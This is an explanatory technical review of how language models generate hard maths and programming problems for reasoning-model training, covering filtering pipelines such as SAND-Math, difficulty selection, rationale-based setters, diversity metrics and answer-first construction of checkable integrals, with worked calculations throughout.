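# Generating hard reasoning problems with language models as training data: checking quality, selecting by difficulty and avoiding circularity

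## What synthetic problem sets are and how models learn from them

A synthetic problem is a training problem written by a language model or an ordinary computer program rather than a person. Developers use these problems mainly to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Most of the problems are in mathematics, logic, science and programming, where a computer can often check the result. Each entry in a problem set contains a problem statement and a *reference answer*, which a program uses to mark the model's attempts. Some sets also include full written solutions.

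A short example comes from SAND-Math, a set that Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025), in *SAND-Math*, built at the chip maker AMD. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced the problem by rewriting an easier one. In plain words it reads:

> Take the whole numbers from 1 to 8 that share no factor with 9. How many subsets of them have a sum divisible by 9 and a product that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9?

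The numbers are 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 27. Eight subsets have a sum divisible by 9: the empty set, the pairs {1,8}, {2,7} and {4,5}, the four numbers left after removing each pair, and the full set. Of these, only {2,4,5,7} and the empty set meet the second condition. The product of {2,4,5,7} is 280, which is 31 × 9 + 1, and the product of the empty set is 1 by convention. The reference answer is therefore 2. If a solver overlooks the empty set and answers 1, the marking program gives it no credit.

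### Why human-written problems run short

The standard hand-made sets are small. GSM8K holds about 8,500 primary-school word problems and MATH holds 12,500 competition problems. Both took a good deal of expert labour to make (*A Mathematical Forum Platform for Collaborative Problem Solving and Dataset Generation*, 2026), and neither grows. The AIME, an American school contest whose answers are all whole numbers, now adds 30 problems a year. *Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,005 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 for training. Pooling many contests gives a larger set. DeepScaleR, the training set in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), contains about 40,000 past problems.

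Training uses more than that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that one run took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and made 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a pool of roughly 208,000 questions across maths, code and logic.

Web forums are an obvious source of more problems. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) collected 620,000 discussions from the Art of Problem Solving forums and extracted 540,000 usable problems. Their software could find a final answer in the discussion for only 190,000 of those. Selecting for difficulty reduces the supply further. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) uses a filter that keeps only problems rated at least 8.5 out of 10, which leaves 5,399 of the roughly 103,000 problems in DeepMath-103K.

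Contributors to *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark that mathematicians wrote to test research-level ability, found that original contest-style problems took a long time to write. Many of them remixed existing contest problems for the benchmark's easier tier, and reported that strong models could often solve even genuinely new remixes quickly.

### Copying solutions and earning rewards

A developer can use a problem set in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce written solutions, which usually come from a stronger model, the *teacher*. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard objective. For a problem x and a solution y made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

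$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where π is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the next token given everything before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the teacher's text surprises the model.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the solution is right, so a model learns a mistaken solution as strongly as a correct one. Developers therefore usually filter solutions before training. Moshkov and colleagues had two teacher models write 5.2 million solutions and kept the 3.2 million that reached the expected answer. For the 350,000 problems without an extracted answer, they used the most frequent answer among the teachers' solutions as the expected one, which is called a *majority-vote label*. Even a problem set that comes largely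 from humans may therefore depend on models for its answers.

The second use is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model being trained writes its own attempts, called *rollouts*, and a program rewards those whose final answer passes a check, so the problem set needs no worked solutions. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with 16 rollouts per question and rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

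Many RLVR systems turn these marks into a training signal with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of G rollouts for one problem. In the simplest case rollout i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. Its *advantage* is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

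$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. To keep each update small, training caps how much the update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

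If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards with mean p is √(p(1−p)), which here is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero because GRPO only compares a model's attempts with one another.

If all 8 rollouts are right, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem gives no training signal from correctness. This is much of the reason developers want *hard* problems. As a model improves, it gets more of a fixed problem set right in every rollout, and those problems use computing time without giving that signal.

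*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. If 1 of 8 rollouts is correct, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. The absolute values of all eight advantages then add up to 66% of the total for a problem with four correct rollouts. Without the division, the figure would be 44%.

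If the reference answer in the worked example is wrong, the same arithmetic rewards the two rollouts that match it and penalises any of the other six that are right.

Developers often combine the two methods. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on a few thousand examples, then RLVR, then SFT on about 800,000 samples largely generated by an intermediate version, then a final round of reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). In *PromptCoT 2.0*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one method for writing problems in both kinds of training. SFT on a teacher's solutions raised a weak 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.8% to 73.1%. Learning from automatic checks on its own attempts raised a much stronger model's score from 87.7% to 92.1%. The researchers call this second approach self-play, though the problems stay fixed while the solver trains.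 Neither result isolates the quality of the problems. Much of the first gain comes from the teacher's solutions, and the second is little more than one extra problem solved on a 30-problem test.

### A short history, and what developers disclose

The early sets, such as MetaMath and WizardMath in 2023, mostly reworked existing problems from GSM8K and MATH, and Manem and colleagues argue that they inherited the modest difficulty of their sources. Large distilled sets such as OpenMathInstruct-2 followed in 2024 and gave smaller models many model-written solutions to copy. DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to RLVR in January 2025. Because a problem then needed only a checkable answer, researchers began to generate problems during training, in some cases through self-play, in which a model that writes problems and a model that solves them improve against each other.

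Companies that train large models vary widely in how fully they describe their use of synthetic problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, gives one of the fuller accounts. The company gathered more than one million maths and science tasks from open collections, commercial vendors and its own synthetic pipelines, then removed many as too easy or defective. Maths questions made up 65% of the final pool. To cover topics that contests neglect, the company had a model design a graduate course in each of 38 areas, list several thousand concepts, and write questions that combine them. The model also had to solve each of its questions and revise any that had a one- or two-line shortcut. For still harder maths, one model wrote problems while independent solvers looked for errors, ambiguities and unintended shortcuts.

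Reflection's account of this work does not give the share of the maths and science pool that was synthetic. According to the same account, the model that wrote the office-work tasks and the model that judged them came from the same family, so the developers added a vote by a model from another family. Only about 42% of the tasks that had passed the first judge also passed this vote.

NVIDIA went further and released its whole set, which began as forum posts. Moshkov and colleagues report that a model produced 260,000 of the 540,000 problems by converting human-written proof exercises into questions with short answers, so nearly half the set is partly synthetic.

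There is little documentation elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues write that synthetic problems have contributed to several recent models but that the technical details are "often scarcely disclosed", and Manem and colleagues make a similar complaint about the training data of leading models. Both teams were releasing open pipelines, so they had some reason to emphasize the lack of disclosure. Still, the published evidence on synthetic problems comes disproportionately from academic groups and companies that release their models' weights, and it may not reflect practice inside closed laboratories.

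### One pipeline by its counts

Training on more problems does not necessarily make a model better. When Bao and colleagues added 5,000 problems written by GPT-5-mini to their 1,005 from the AIME, a small model's accuracy on recent AIME papers rose only from 11.5% to about 12%. They attribute this partly to a lack of variety. Much of the work in a pipeline for synthetic problems therefore goes into discarding problems. SAND-Math is a convenient example because its developers publish a count at almost every stage.

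| Step | Model or tool | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write problems | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 23,437 |
| Solve each twice, keep if the answers agree | DeepSeek-R1 | 5,859 | 17,578 |
| Remove near-duplicates | Text-similarity software | 1,293 | 16,285 |
| Remove overlap with tests | Similarity search, then Llama-3.3-70B as judge | 4 | 16,281 |
| Keep problems the solver gets wrong | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7,070 | 9,211 |
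| Remove problems that resemble web pages | Web search and text similarity | 369 | 8,842 |

**Writing.** The developers use a prompt of only a few lines to ask DeepSeek-R1 for one new problem at the level of a national or international olympiad. The problem must have a single non-negative integer as its answer and draw mainly on one randomly chosen branch of maths, with elements of another. They also ask for a solution, to keep the problem solvable, and then discard that solution. The resulting problems may resemble olympiad problems without being as hard.

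**Answering.** DeepSeek-R1 then solves each problem twice from scratch. If both attempts reach the same answer, the problem is kept and that answer becomes the reference answer. A quarter of the problems fail this check. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right, because the same model wrote the problem and both solutions and may make the same mistake each time.

**Removing duplicates and test problems.** The duplicate filter uses a similarity threshold of 0.99, so it catches little beyond near-copies. To check for test overlap, software finds the five test problems nearest to each new problem, and a judge model decides whether the new problem is identical to any of them or a paraphrase. The judge found four such problems, which Manem and colleagues interpret as a sign of novelty. It may be, but the judge's instructions do not cover problems that teach the same trick as a test problem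 in different words.

**Selecting by difficulty.** The solver, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is also the model that the developers later train. They keep only the problems on which it fails to produce the reference answer, 56.6% of those remaining. It is unclear how many of these are hard and how many are broken, because a solver also fails when the reference answer is wrong.

The last filter searches for each problem online and drops it if any result has a similarity score above 0.85. This leaves 8,842 problems, 37.7% of the original number.

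The counts in the main text are consistent with each other, but an appendix to the same paper gives different rates: 85% of problems pass the agreement check, 41% of those pass the difficulty filter, and about 35% remain overall. The appendix rates are also consistent with each other (0.85 × 0.41 ≈ 0.35), so they probably describe another version of the pipeline.

Manem and colleagues also tried to make existing problems harder, a step they call difficulty hiking. DeepSeek-R1 rewrites a problem to include an advanced theorem and a concept from a random branch of maths. On a sample, the mean rating from a judge model rose from 5.02 to 5.98 out of 10. One of their published examples, which the judge rated 7, suggests some caution about such ratings. It defines a function f with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), requires that f(2θ) = 2f(θ) + f(sin²θ) for every angle θ, and then describes a game in which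 a player may move from n to a smaller m only if f(m) = f(n) − 1. The first rule already makes f(2θ) equal to 2f(θ), so f(sin²θ) must be zero for every θ. That makes f zero between 0 and 1, and by the first rule zero everywhere. A legal move would need 0 = −1, so nobody can ever move. Every position from 0 to 2,024 therefore counts toward the answer, which is 2,025.

For the final test, the developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on LIMO, an existing set of 817 carefully chosen problems with solutions, and then on LIMO plus 500 SAND-Math problems. Adding the SAND-Math problems raised the average score over four maths tests from 71.5 to 73.3. Adding 500 problems from a human-written set instead raised it to 72.5. The paper's headline claim is a 17.85-point lead over the next-best synthetic set, MetaMathQA, on the 2025 AIME. Most of that lead arises because adding MetaMathQA lowered the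 score from 44.5 to 31.0, while adding SAND-Math raised it to 48.9. The published training runs used at most 1,500 SAND-Math problems at a time, so we can't tell from them how training on all 8,842 would affect scores.

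## Writing hard problems with a language model

The simplest way to get a hard problem is to ask a strong model for one. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Proposing*, tried this with five of the strongest models of early 2026. They gave each model detailed topics and asked for the hardest problems it could write, with correct and checkable answers. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter solver separately on 10,000 examples from each source. All five sets slightly lowered the solver's average score on four contest tests, from 34.2% before training to between 31.4% with problems from Gemini 3 Pro and 33.8% with problems from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

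The experiment doesn't show whether those problems were too easy or had wrong answers. *PromptCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect easy ones. A language model writes what is likely given its training text, and olympiad problems are scarce in that text. If the request names only a topic and a level, the model will most likely write a familiar exercise, perhaps with larger numbers or an advanced theorem in the wording. The SAND-Math counts fit this explanation. Although the request was for olympiad difficulty, a mid-sized solver answered 43% of the problems that reached the difficulty filter.

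### Rewriting a seed problem

The oldest remedy is to start from a *seed problem*, an existing problem that the *setter* (the model that writes problems) has to change. In one GSM8K seed, roughly, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The solver has to find her daily earnings, which are 9 × 2 = $18. One of MetaMath's rewriting methods reverses such a problem, so that the ducks lay x eggs, Janet earns $18, and the solver has to find x. Evol-Instruct, the method behind WizardMath, asks the setter for a more complex version. The setter might cut the price to $1.50 for every egg sold after the sixth, which makes the answer 6 × 2 + 3 × 1.50 = $16.50.

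This takes only one short request per problem, and a problem that the setter only rewords can keep its old answer. But the instruction is the only control on difficulty, and the new problem is still a short chain of arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues tested how hard such problems are with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a strong maths model of its time. It solved 30% of the 2024 AIME, but 66% of the problems they made with Evol-Instruct and 61% of those in NuminaMath, whose setter also starts from existing problems.

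Training results support the same conclusion. In Jiao and colleagues' comparison, training on either MetaMath or WizardMath lowered the 4-billion-parameter solver's average score by more than three points. The solver already had pass rates of 85% to 89% on two samples of MetaMath, so most groups of rollouts would have had little or no difference in reward for GRPO to learn from.

### Writing without a seed

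A chat model's training data contains a marker that opens each user's message. If a developer supplies only that marker, the model continues with a message of its own, and a model fine-tuned on maths problems continues with a maths problem. The input is practically empty. The output might be: "How many four-digit numbers have digits that add up to 9?" (There are 165.)

ScaleQuest (Ding and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to write problems from scratch. *ScaleDiff* (Pei, Pan and colleagues, 2025) summarises ScaleQuest's second training step. A model first made some of the generated problems more solvable or more difficult, and the setter then learned to prefer the improved versions.

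Once the setter is trained, generating each problem takes only a few dozen tokens. Difficulty comes from the fine-tuning problems and the preference step, so the developer can't ask for a particular level or topic. Pei and colleagues argue that ScaleQuest and similar methods still produced problems of limited difficulty, partly because their developers had not designed them specifically for hard problems.

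### Combining skills

Shah and colleagues controlled the content more directly in MATH², a 2024 set. A strong model first listed the skills that the problems in MATH require. It then received random pairs of those skills and wrote a problem for each. For example, a setter given "counting without repetition" and "divisibility" could ask how many three-digit numbers with different digits from 1 to 5 are divisible by 4. (The last two digits must be 12, 24, 32 or 52, and three choices remain for the first, so the answer is 12.) People then checked and corrected the problems, which kept quality high but limited the size of the set.

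Shah and colleagues found that a model's success rate on MATH² was roughly the square of its success rate on MATH. We would expect this if each MATH² problem needs two skills and the model applies each independently with probability p, giving a success rate of p². A model at 80% on MATH would fall to 64%. By the same arithmetic, pairing skills stops being enough to make problems hard as models improve, because a model at 95% falls only to about 90%.

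Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *MathSmith*, removed the people and chose stranger ingredients. They used GPT-4o to extract about 11,000 concepts with short explanations from PlanetMath, an online encyclopedia of advanced mathematics. The setter receives five at random and must write a problem that uses at least two of nine difficulty features, such as hidden conditions, misleading information or extreme cases. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 examples, on which the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter setter. They then trained it further with GRPO. Apart from a part for correct format, the reward was

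$$r = 0.7 \times \frac{\text{mean solution length}}{\text{maximum length}} + 0.3 \times m,$$

where a teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solves the problem five times and m is 1 if more than half of its answers agree.

Solution length is a risky proxy for difficulty because contradictory problems can also produce long solutions. If the teacher uses half the maximum length on a clear problem and its answers agree, the reward is 0.35 for length plus 0.3 for agreement, or 0.65. A contradictory problem on which the teacher writes up to the limit and gives five different answers gets a higher reward of 0.70.

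One of the paper's examples shows that the agreement term does not remove every contradiction. The setter received the "quadratic resolvent", a quadratic equation that helps to solve a cubic, and wrote a problem about the cubic y³ − 27y − 27 = 0, but included the resolvent of a different cubic. The problem defines two numbers u and v whose sum must be the cubic's positive root, about 5.64, but the stated resolvent makes u + v about 2.05. The problem also requires u and v to have greatest common divisor 1, although neither is a whole number.

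Zhan and colleagues report that the share of usable problems rose from 71.5% before reinforcement learning to 95.4% after it. A problem counts as usable if it is correctly formatted and the teacher can solve it with a valid answer. This is a weaker requirement than being *well-posed*, which means that the problem's conditions are consistent and sufficient to determine the answer. They also show that Qwen3-30B-A3B reasons for longer on MathSmith's problems than on those in other sets. Because the setter was trained to write problems that lengthen that same model's solutions, this result mostly confirms that the training worked.

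Training solvers on the problems gives better evidence. With 50,000 problems per method and the same teacher throughout, training on MathSmith's problems raised Qwen3-8B's average score on three hard tests from 65.4% to 71.8%, compared with 67.9% for PromptCoT's problems. Two of the three tests have only 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer raises the score on either by 3.3 points. The two smallest solvers, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, did slightly worse when trained on MathSmith's problems than on rival sets.

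Jiao and colleagues let the setter test a combination before committing to it. Their library describes each skill by its purpose, a way to build a problem with it, its effect on difficulty and a hint about tools. A 4-billion-parameter setter drafts a problem from several skills, runs code to check parts of it, and revises. It may also drop a skill that doesn't fit, which raised the share of valid problems from 68.7% to 82.3%. Its training reward for a finished problem q is

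$$r(q) = V(q)\,\bigl(R + \mathbb{1}[\rho(q)>0]\,\lambda\,(1-\rho(q))\bigr).$$

V(q) is 1 if a panel of verifiers accepts the problem and 0 otherwise, and ρ(q) is the share of another model's 16 attempts that succeed. R and λ are fixed weights. If both weights are 1, an accepted problem that the other model solves in 4 of 16 attempts earns 1.75, and one that it always solves earns 1. An accepted problem that it never solves also earns only 1, because the problem may be broken.

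Checking takes a lot of compute. Three large models each spend up to 36,000 tokens on every problem, one of them then reviews the result, and the 16 attempts add to the total. With this procedure, the solver that had averaged 34.2% reached 38.3%. A comparison that kept GPT-5.2 as the setter is better evidence about the procedure. Its problems led to a score of 32.8% when it was asked for them directly, 34.6% with the skill library, and 36.4% with the library and the cycle of drafting, checking and revising. The cycle also removes faulty problems, so the gain from it may not come from harder problems.

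Jiao and colleagues also report that a solver with 30 billion parameters scored 91.6% on the 2025 AIME. Their figures for competing problem sets are identical to those in the PromptCoT 2.0 paper, where the solvers were trained with a different algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the problems.

Their main worked example shows that a problem can include several topics without requiring a solver to combine them. The setter received a fact about differential inequalities, one about sequences and one about polynomial ideals. Its first draft required a sequence that grows steadily, but the inequality forces every term to be zero. The setter detected the conflict and changed the task to proving that the growth is zero. It kept the polynomial part as a separate check that has no bearing on the proof. The p² argument doesn't apply to the final problem, because a solver can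 use the skills separately and almost trivially. The problem is also a proof task whose conclusion appears in the question, so a program can't mark it by comparing final answers.

### Writing a rationale first

Reasoning models solve hard problems better if they write intermediate steps. In the first version of PromptCoT, Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to writing problems. Their model receives a list of concepts, writes a *rationale* (an account of how a teacher might design a problem from them), and then writes the problem.

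One of their examples starts from exponents, modular arithmetic, prime numbers and congruence theorems, and ends with a real AIME problem, which is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. A useful rationale would be to choose a number too large to factor by hand and then use a rule about its factors. Any odd prime that divides a number of the form n⁸ + 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 16. The two smallest such primes are 17 and 97, and 17 does not divide 2019⁸ + 1, so the answer is 97.

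In symbols, with c for the concepts, z for a rationale and x for the problem,

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, c)\, p(z \mid c).$$

A rationale helps if it is both easy to reach from the concepts and likely to lead to the problem. Some invented numbers make this concrete:

| Rationale | p(z given c) | p(x given z and c) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a standard exercise on remainders | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
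| Ask for a factor of a number too large to factor by hand | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Write out this exact problem | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

The middle row accounts for 96% of the total. The standard exercise is easy to think of but almost never leads to the AIME problem. Nobody would come up with the exact wording from four general concepts, though it leads to the problem every time.

To build training data, Zhao and colleagues took 6,365 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums. One model listed five concepts for each problem, and three models worked backwards from the finished problem to write rationales. They trained an 8-billion-parameter setter on the results, and then on those of its own problems that two judge models both rated "perfect". Removing the rationale lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter solver's score from 78.4% to 67.0% on 500 MATH problems, and from 26.7% (eight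 problems) to 10.0% (three) on the 2024 AIME.

The problems were also harder for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which matched the reference answer on 48.9% of them, compared with 61% to 73% on rival sets. However, the reference answers were majority-vote labels from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and a correct answer is marked as a failure when the label is wrong. Neither of the paper's two printed examples has a definite answer. One refers to a missing diagram. The other reduces to counting the places where three consecutive terms of a sequence are equal, but it doesn't specify the sequence, so the answer could be 2,017 if the sequence is constant or 0 if it alternates.

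In the first version the rationales came from a fixed instruction. For PromptCoT 2.0, Zhao and colleagues made them trainable with *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. The hidden part here is the rationale. They used two models, a rationale writer and a setter, and alternated between two steps:

1. The rationale writer sees a seed problem with its concepts and proposes eight rationales. The setter scores each one by log p(x | z, c) + log p(z | c), and the rationale writer trains on the best.
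2. The setter trains to produce the improved rationale and then the problem, given only the concepts.

The invented numbers above give scores of −11.6, −7.6 and −11.5, so the middle rationale ranks first. After training, the setter receives only the concepts, and the rationale writer is no longer needed.

The score measures the probability the setter assigns to the seed problems, not their difficulty. The seeds were the same 6,365 contest problems plus 9,221 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. Difficulty therefore comes from the seeds, and the method only helps the setter imitate them better. Training on only the best rationale for each problem also favours one route to it, which may reduce variety.

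To gauge difficulty, the researchers drew 1,000 problems from each of several sets. They recorded how often Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave the same answer as GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and how many tokens GPT-OSS-120B used.

| Set | Share answered correctly | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenR1 | 32.3% | 7,128 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 28.9% | 18,437 |
| PromptCoT | 24.7% | 29,426 |
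| OpenThoughts3 | 21.3% | 30,054 |
| PromptCoT 2.0 | 18.5% | 37,373 |

Problems from PromptCoT 2.0 have the lowest accuracy and the longest solutions, even without a difficulty filter. But ambiguous or contradictory problems would also produce long reasoning and disagreement between two models, so some of the difference may come from defects in the problems.

The clearest evidence for the loop comes from an ablation, a test that removes one component. Without the loop, a 7-billion-parameter solver's score fell from 65.6% to 59.0% on the 2025 AIME and from 46.5% to 41.3% on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT). The better-known gains for a strong 30-billion-parameter solver, from 85.0% to 89.8% on AIME and from 71.4% to 76.7% on HMMT, are harder to attribute to synthetic problems, because only 4,357 of the 11,209 problems in that training run (39%) came from PromptCoT 2.0 and the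 rest came from existing collections.

Two of the published examples show what imitating seeds can produce. One asks for how many whole numbers n up to 2005 the divisor sums of 1 through n add up to an odd number. The answer in its rationale, 1,018, is correct. The problem is a close variant of a 2005 AIME problem that uses the number of divisors instead of their sum.

The other example asks for the largest perimeter of a cross-section of a unit cube, cut by a plane that avoids the vertices. The rationale gives 3√2, about 4.24, from a regular hexagon. But the plane x = y + 0.1 gives a rectangle with perimeter 4.55, and moving the plane closer to x = y brings the perimeter closer to 4.83. The plane that reaches 4.83 passes through four vertices, so the problem seems to have no maximum. The reference answers for training come from solutions written by other models, so the rationale's mistake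 would not pass directly into the training set, but a majority vote can't fix a problem that has no answer.

### Training a setter on hard problems

If a model writes problems like those it has seen, a developer can show it only hard ones. To find hard problems with little computation, Pei and colleagues used AdaptThink, a model that other researchers had trained to skip its long reasoning when it could do so without losing accuracy. They counted a problem as difficult if AdaptThink's first token showed that it was starting to reason. Generating one token per problem takes far less computation than generating several full attempts.

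AdaptThink marked 192,000 of 558,000 existing problems as difficult. To test the label, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter solver separately on equal-sized subsets, all with solutions from the same teacher. Its average score over five tests was 56.6% after training on difficult problems, 53.3% after training on a random selection and 45.1% after training on easy ones.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter setter on the text of the difficult problems alone, with the same nearly empty input as ScaleQuest. AdaptThink rated 88% of its output as difficult. A teacher model, Qwen3-8B, wrote one solution to each problem. The developers dropped badly formatted or repetitive solutions, and problems on which the untrained solver's answer already matched the teacher's.

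The headline gain of 11.3% is relative, from an average of 59.2% to 65.9%, and the training set had meanwhile tripled to 1.7 million examples. At a fixed size of 192,000 the effect of each step is easier to see:

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Setter trained on all problems, no filter | 50.4% |
| Setter trained on difficult problems, no filter | 55.3% |
| Setter trained on difficult problems, with filter | 58.4% |
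| Existing difficult problems, same teacher | 55.6% |

So before filtering, the synthetic problems were about as useful as the existing hard ones. Pei and colleagues leave the correctness of the problems themselves to future work. Their difficulty filter, like SAND-Math's, can keep a problem because its reference answer is wrong.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QueST*, went a step further and taught the setter to prefer its own hardest output. They worked on programming problems, where the input to the setter is a set of related concepts and a few examples, and the output is a full problem statement. They measured difficulty by disagreement. A model writes M programs for one problem, and each runs on T test inputs. If fₜ programs give the most common output on input t, the difficulty is

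$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{f_t}{M}.$$

If eight programs run on three inputs and the largest agreeing groups contain 8, 4 and 3 programs respectively, the average agreement is 0.625 and δ is 0.375. The measure needs no reference answer, so it is convenient for new problems.

Hu and colleagues tested δ as a filter before using it on the setter. From 50,000 generated problems, they chose several groups of 3,000 and trained a solver on each. The solver trained on the highest-δ group scored 39.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 36.3% for a random group and 32.4% for the lowest-δ group. Training on the problems with the longest solutions gave 38.4%, and those solutions were about 60% longer than the ones in the highest-δ group.

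To train the setter, Hu and colleagues had it write eight problems from each prompt and kept only the one with the highest δ. They also favoured combinations of concepts that human raters had found difficult in existing problems. At eight programs per problem, each training example would require 64 attempted solutions. The trained setter produced 100,000 problems, and an 8-billion-parameter base model trained on them scored higher than the standard Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench. The evidence covers only programming, though Hu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to maths. Programs also disagree when a problem statement is ambiguous, and the method removes only problems for which more than half of the outputs are missing. Other systems keep training the solver alongside the setter, so which problems count as hard changes as the solver improves.

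### Variety within the set

A setter that has learned what earns a reward, or what its seeds look like, can write the same problem many times in different words. "How many handshakes take place if 12 people all greet each other?" and "How many chords join 12 points on a circle?" share few words, but both ask for the number of pairs among 12 things, which is 66. Problems with nearly the same wording can also need different methods. "In how many ways can dominoes cover a 2 × 10 board?" has the answer 89, which a solver can reach with a sequence where each number is the sum of the previous two. For a 3 × 10 board the answer is 571, and the rule for reaching it is more complicated.

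Software for finding near-duplicates mostly compares wording. It usually removes exact copies first, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It then breaks each problem into short runs of words and divides the number of runs that two problems share by the total number of distinct runs across the two. This ratio, called the *Jaccard similarity*, is 0.75 if they share 36 of 48 distinct runs. A set of one million problems contains about 500 billion pairs, so developers use hashing to group likely matches and compare only those.

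To catch paraphrases, the software uses an embedding model to turn each problem into a list of numbers, then compares the directions of those lists. The developer must choose a similarity threshold above which two problems count as duplicates. A threshold below SAND-Math's 0.99 would catch more rewording, but it would also start to treat pairs like the two domino problems as duplicates, and it might still keep both the handshake and chord problems.

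Random ingredients don't guarantee variety either. Drawing five concepts from 11,000 allows more than 10¹⁸ combinations, but MathSmith's setter may ignore some of the five it is given. In both printed examples, it chose two main concepts that seemed to go together. Distance from other problem sets doesn't establish variety, either. Zhao and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the problems in each set and found that PromptCoT 2.0's average was far from the others. But averages don't measure how much the problems within a set differ, so a set containing a million copies of one unusual problem would also be far from the others.

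*Prismatic Synthesis*, a 2025 paper by Jung and colleagues, measures variety by what an example would teach. For each problem and its solution, they compute the gradient of a small model, which is the direction in which training on that example would change the model's parameters. Two examples with different wording but nearly the same gradient count as nearly the same. Their score, G-Vendi, is in essence the effective number of distinct directions:

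$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr),$$

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between gradients, scaled to add up to 1. Three examples with identical gradients score 1, and three with unrelated gradients score 3. If two are identical and one is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89.

Across more than 300 training runs with data amount and quality held constant, the gradient-based variety score had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with performance on tests unlike the training data. Measures based on wording or embeddings predicted performance less well. Jung and colleagues then used gradients to steer generation. They prompted the setter for more problems like those in sparsely filled regions of gradient space and kept the new ones that fell there. With data from a 32-billion-parameter model, they trained a 7-billion-parameter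 solver that beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size on six of seven tests, although DeepSeek had used the 671-billion-parameter R1 as teacher. Because the gradient depends on the written solution as well as the problem, part of the measured variety may come from how the teacher solved the problems.

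## Building problems whose answers a program can check

Several of the published examples in the last section have no definite answer because a model wrote the question before the answer was settled. A developer can avoid this by choosing the answer first and building a question around it, or by writing a program that computes the answer. A model may still word the question, but the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

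### Integrals

Integration suits this approach because it is hard to do and easy to undo. Suppose a developer starts from the function F(x) = −sin(ln x)/x, for x above 0. Differentiating it takes one line:

$$F'(x) = -\frac{x\cdot\frac{\cos(\ln x)}{x} - \sin(\ln x)}{x^2} = \frac{\sin(\ln x) - \cos(\ln x)}{x^2}.$$

The problem is to integrate the expression on the right. The solver is given only this expression and has to find a method, such as substituting u = ln x. The marking program only has to differentiate the solver's answer and compare the result with the expression in the question. It therefore accepts F(x) plus any constant, in any equivalent form that the algebra software can recognise. If the program can only compare numbers, the developer can ask for the integral from 1 to e^(π/2), which is −e^(−π/2), or about −0.208.

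The integrand is adapted from a problem that VHG produced and checked by differentiation. VHG is a self-play system described in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

The answer-first method is older than reasoning models. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) generated 40 million integrals by differentiating random functions, and used them to train a small neural network. They noticed that this method favors long problems with short answers, because derivatives tend to be longer than the functions they come from. The problems averaged 70 symbols and the answers 21. When they instead had algebra software integrate random functions, the problems averaged 19 symbols and the answers 50. The answer-first method almost never produces a simple-looking problem such as the integral of x³ sin x, because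 the answer has four terms and a random generator is very unlikely to write exactly those four.

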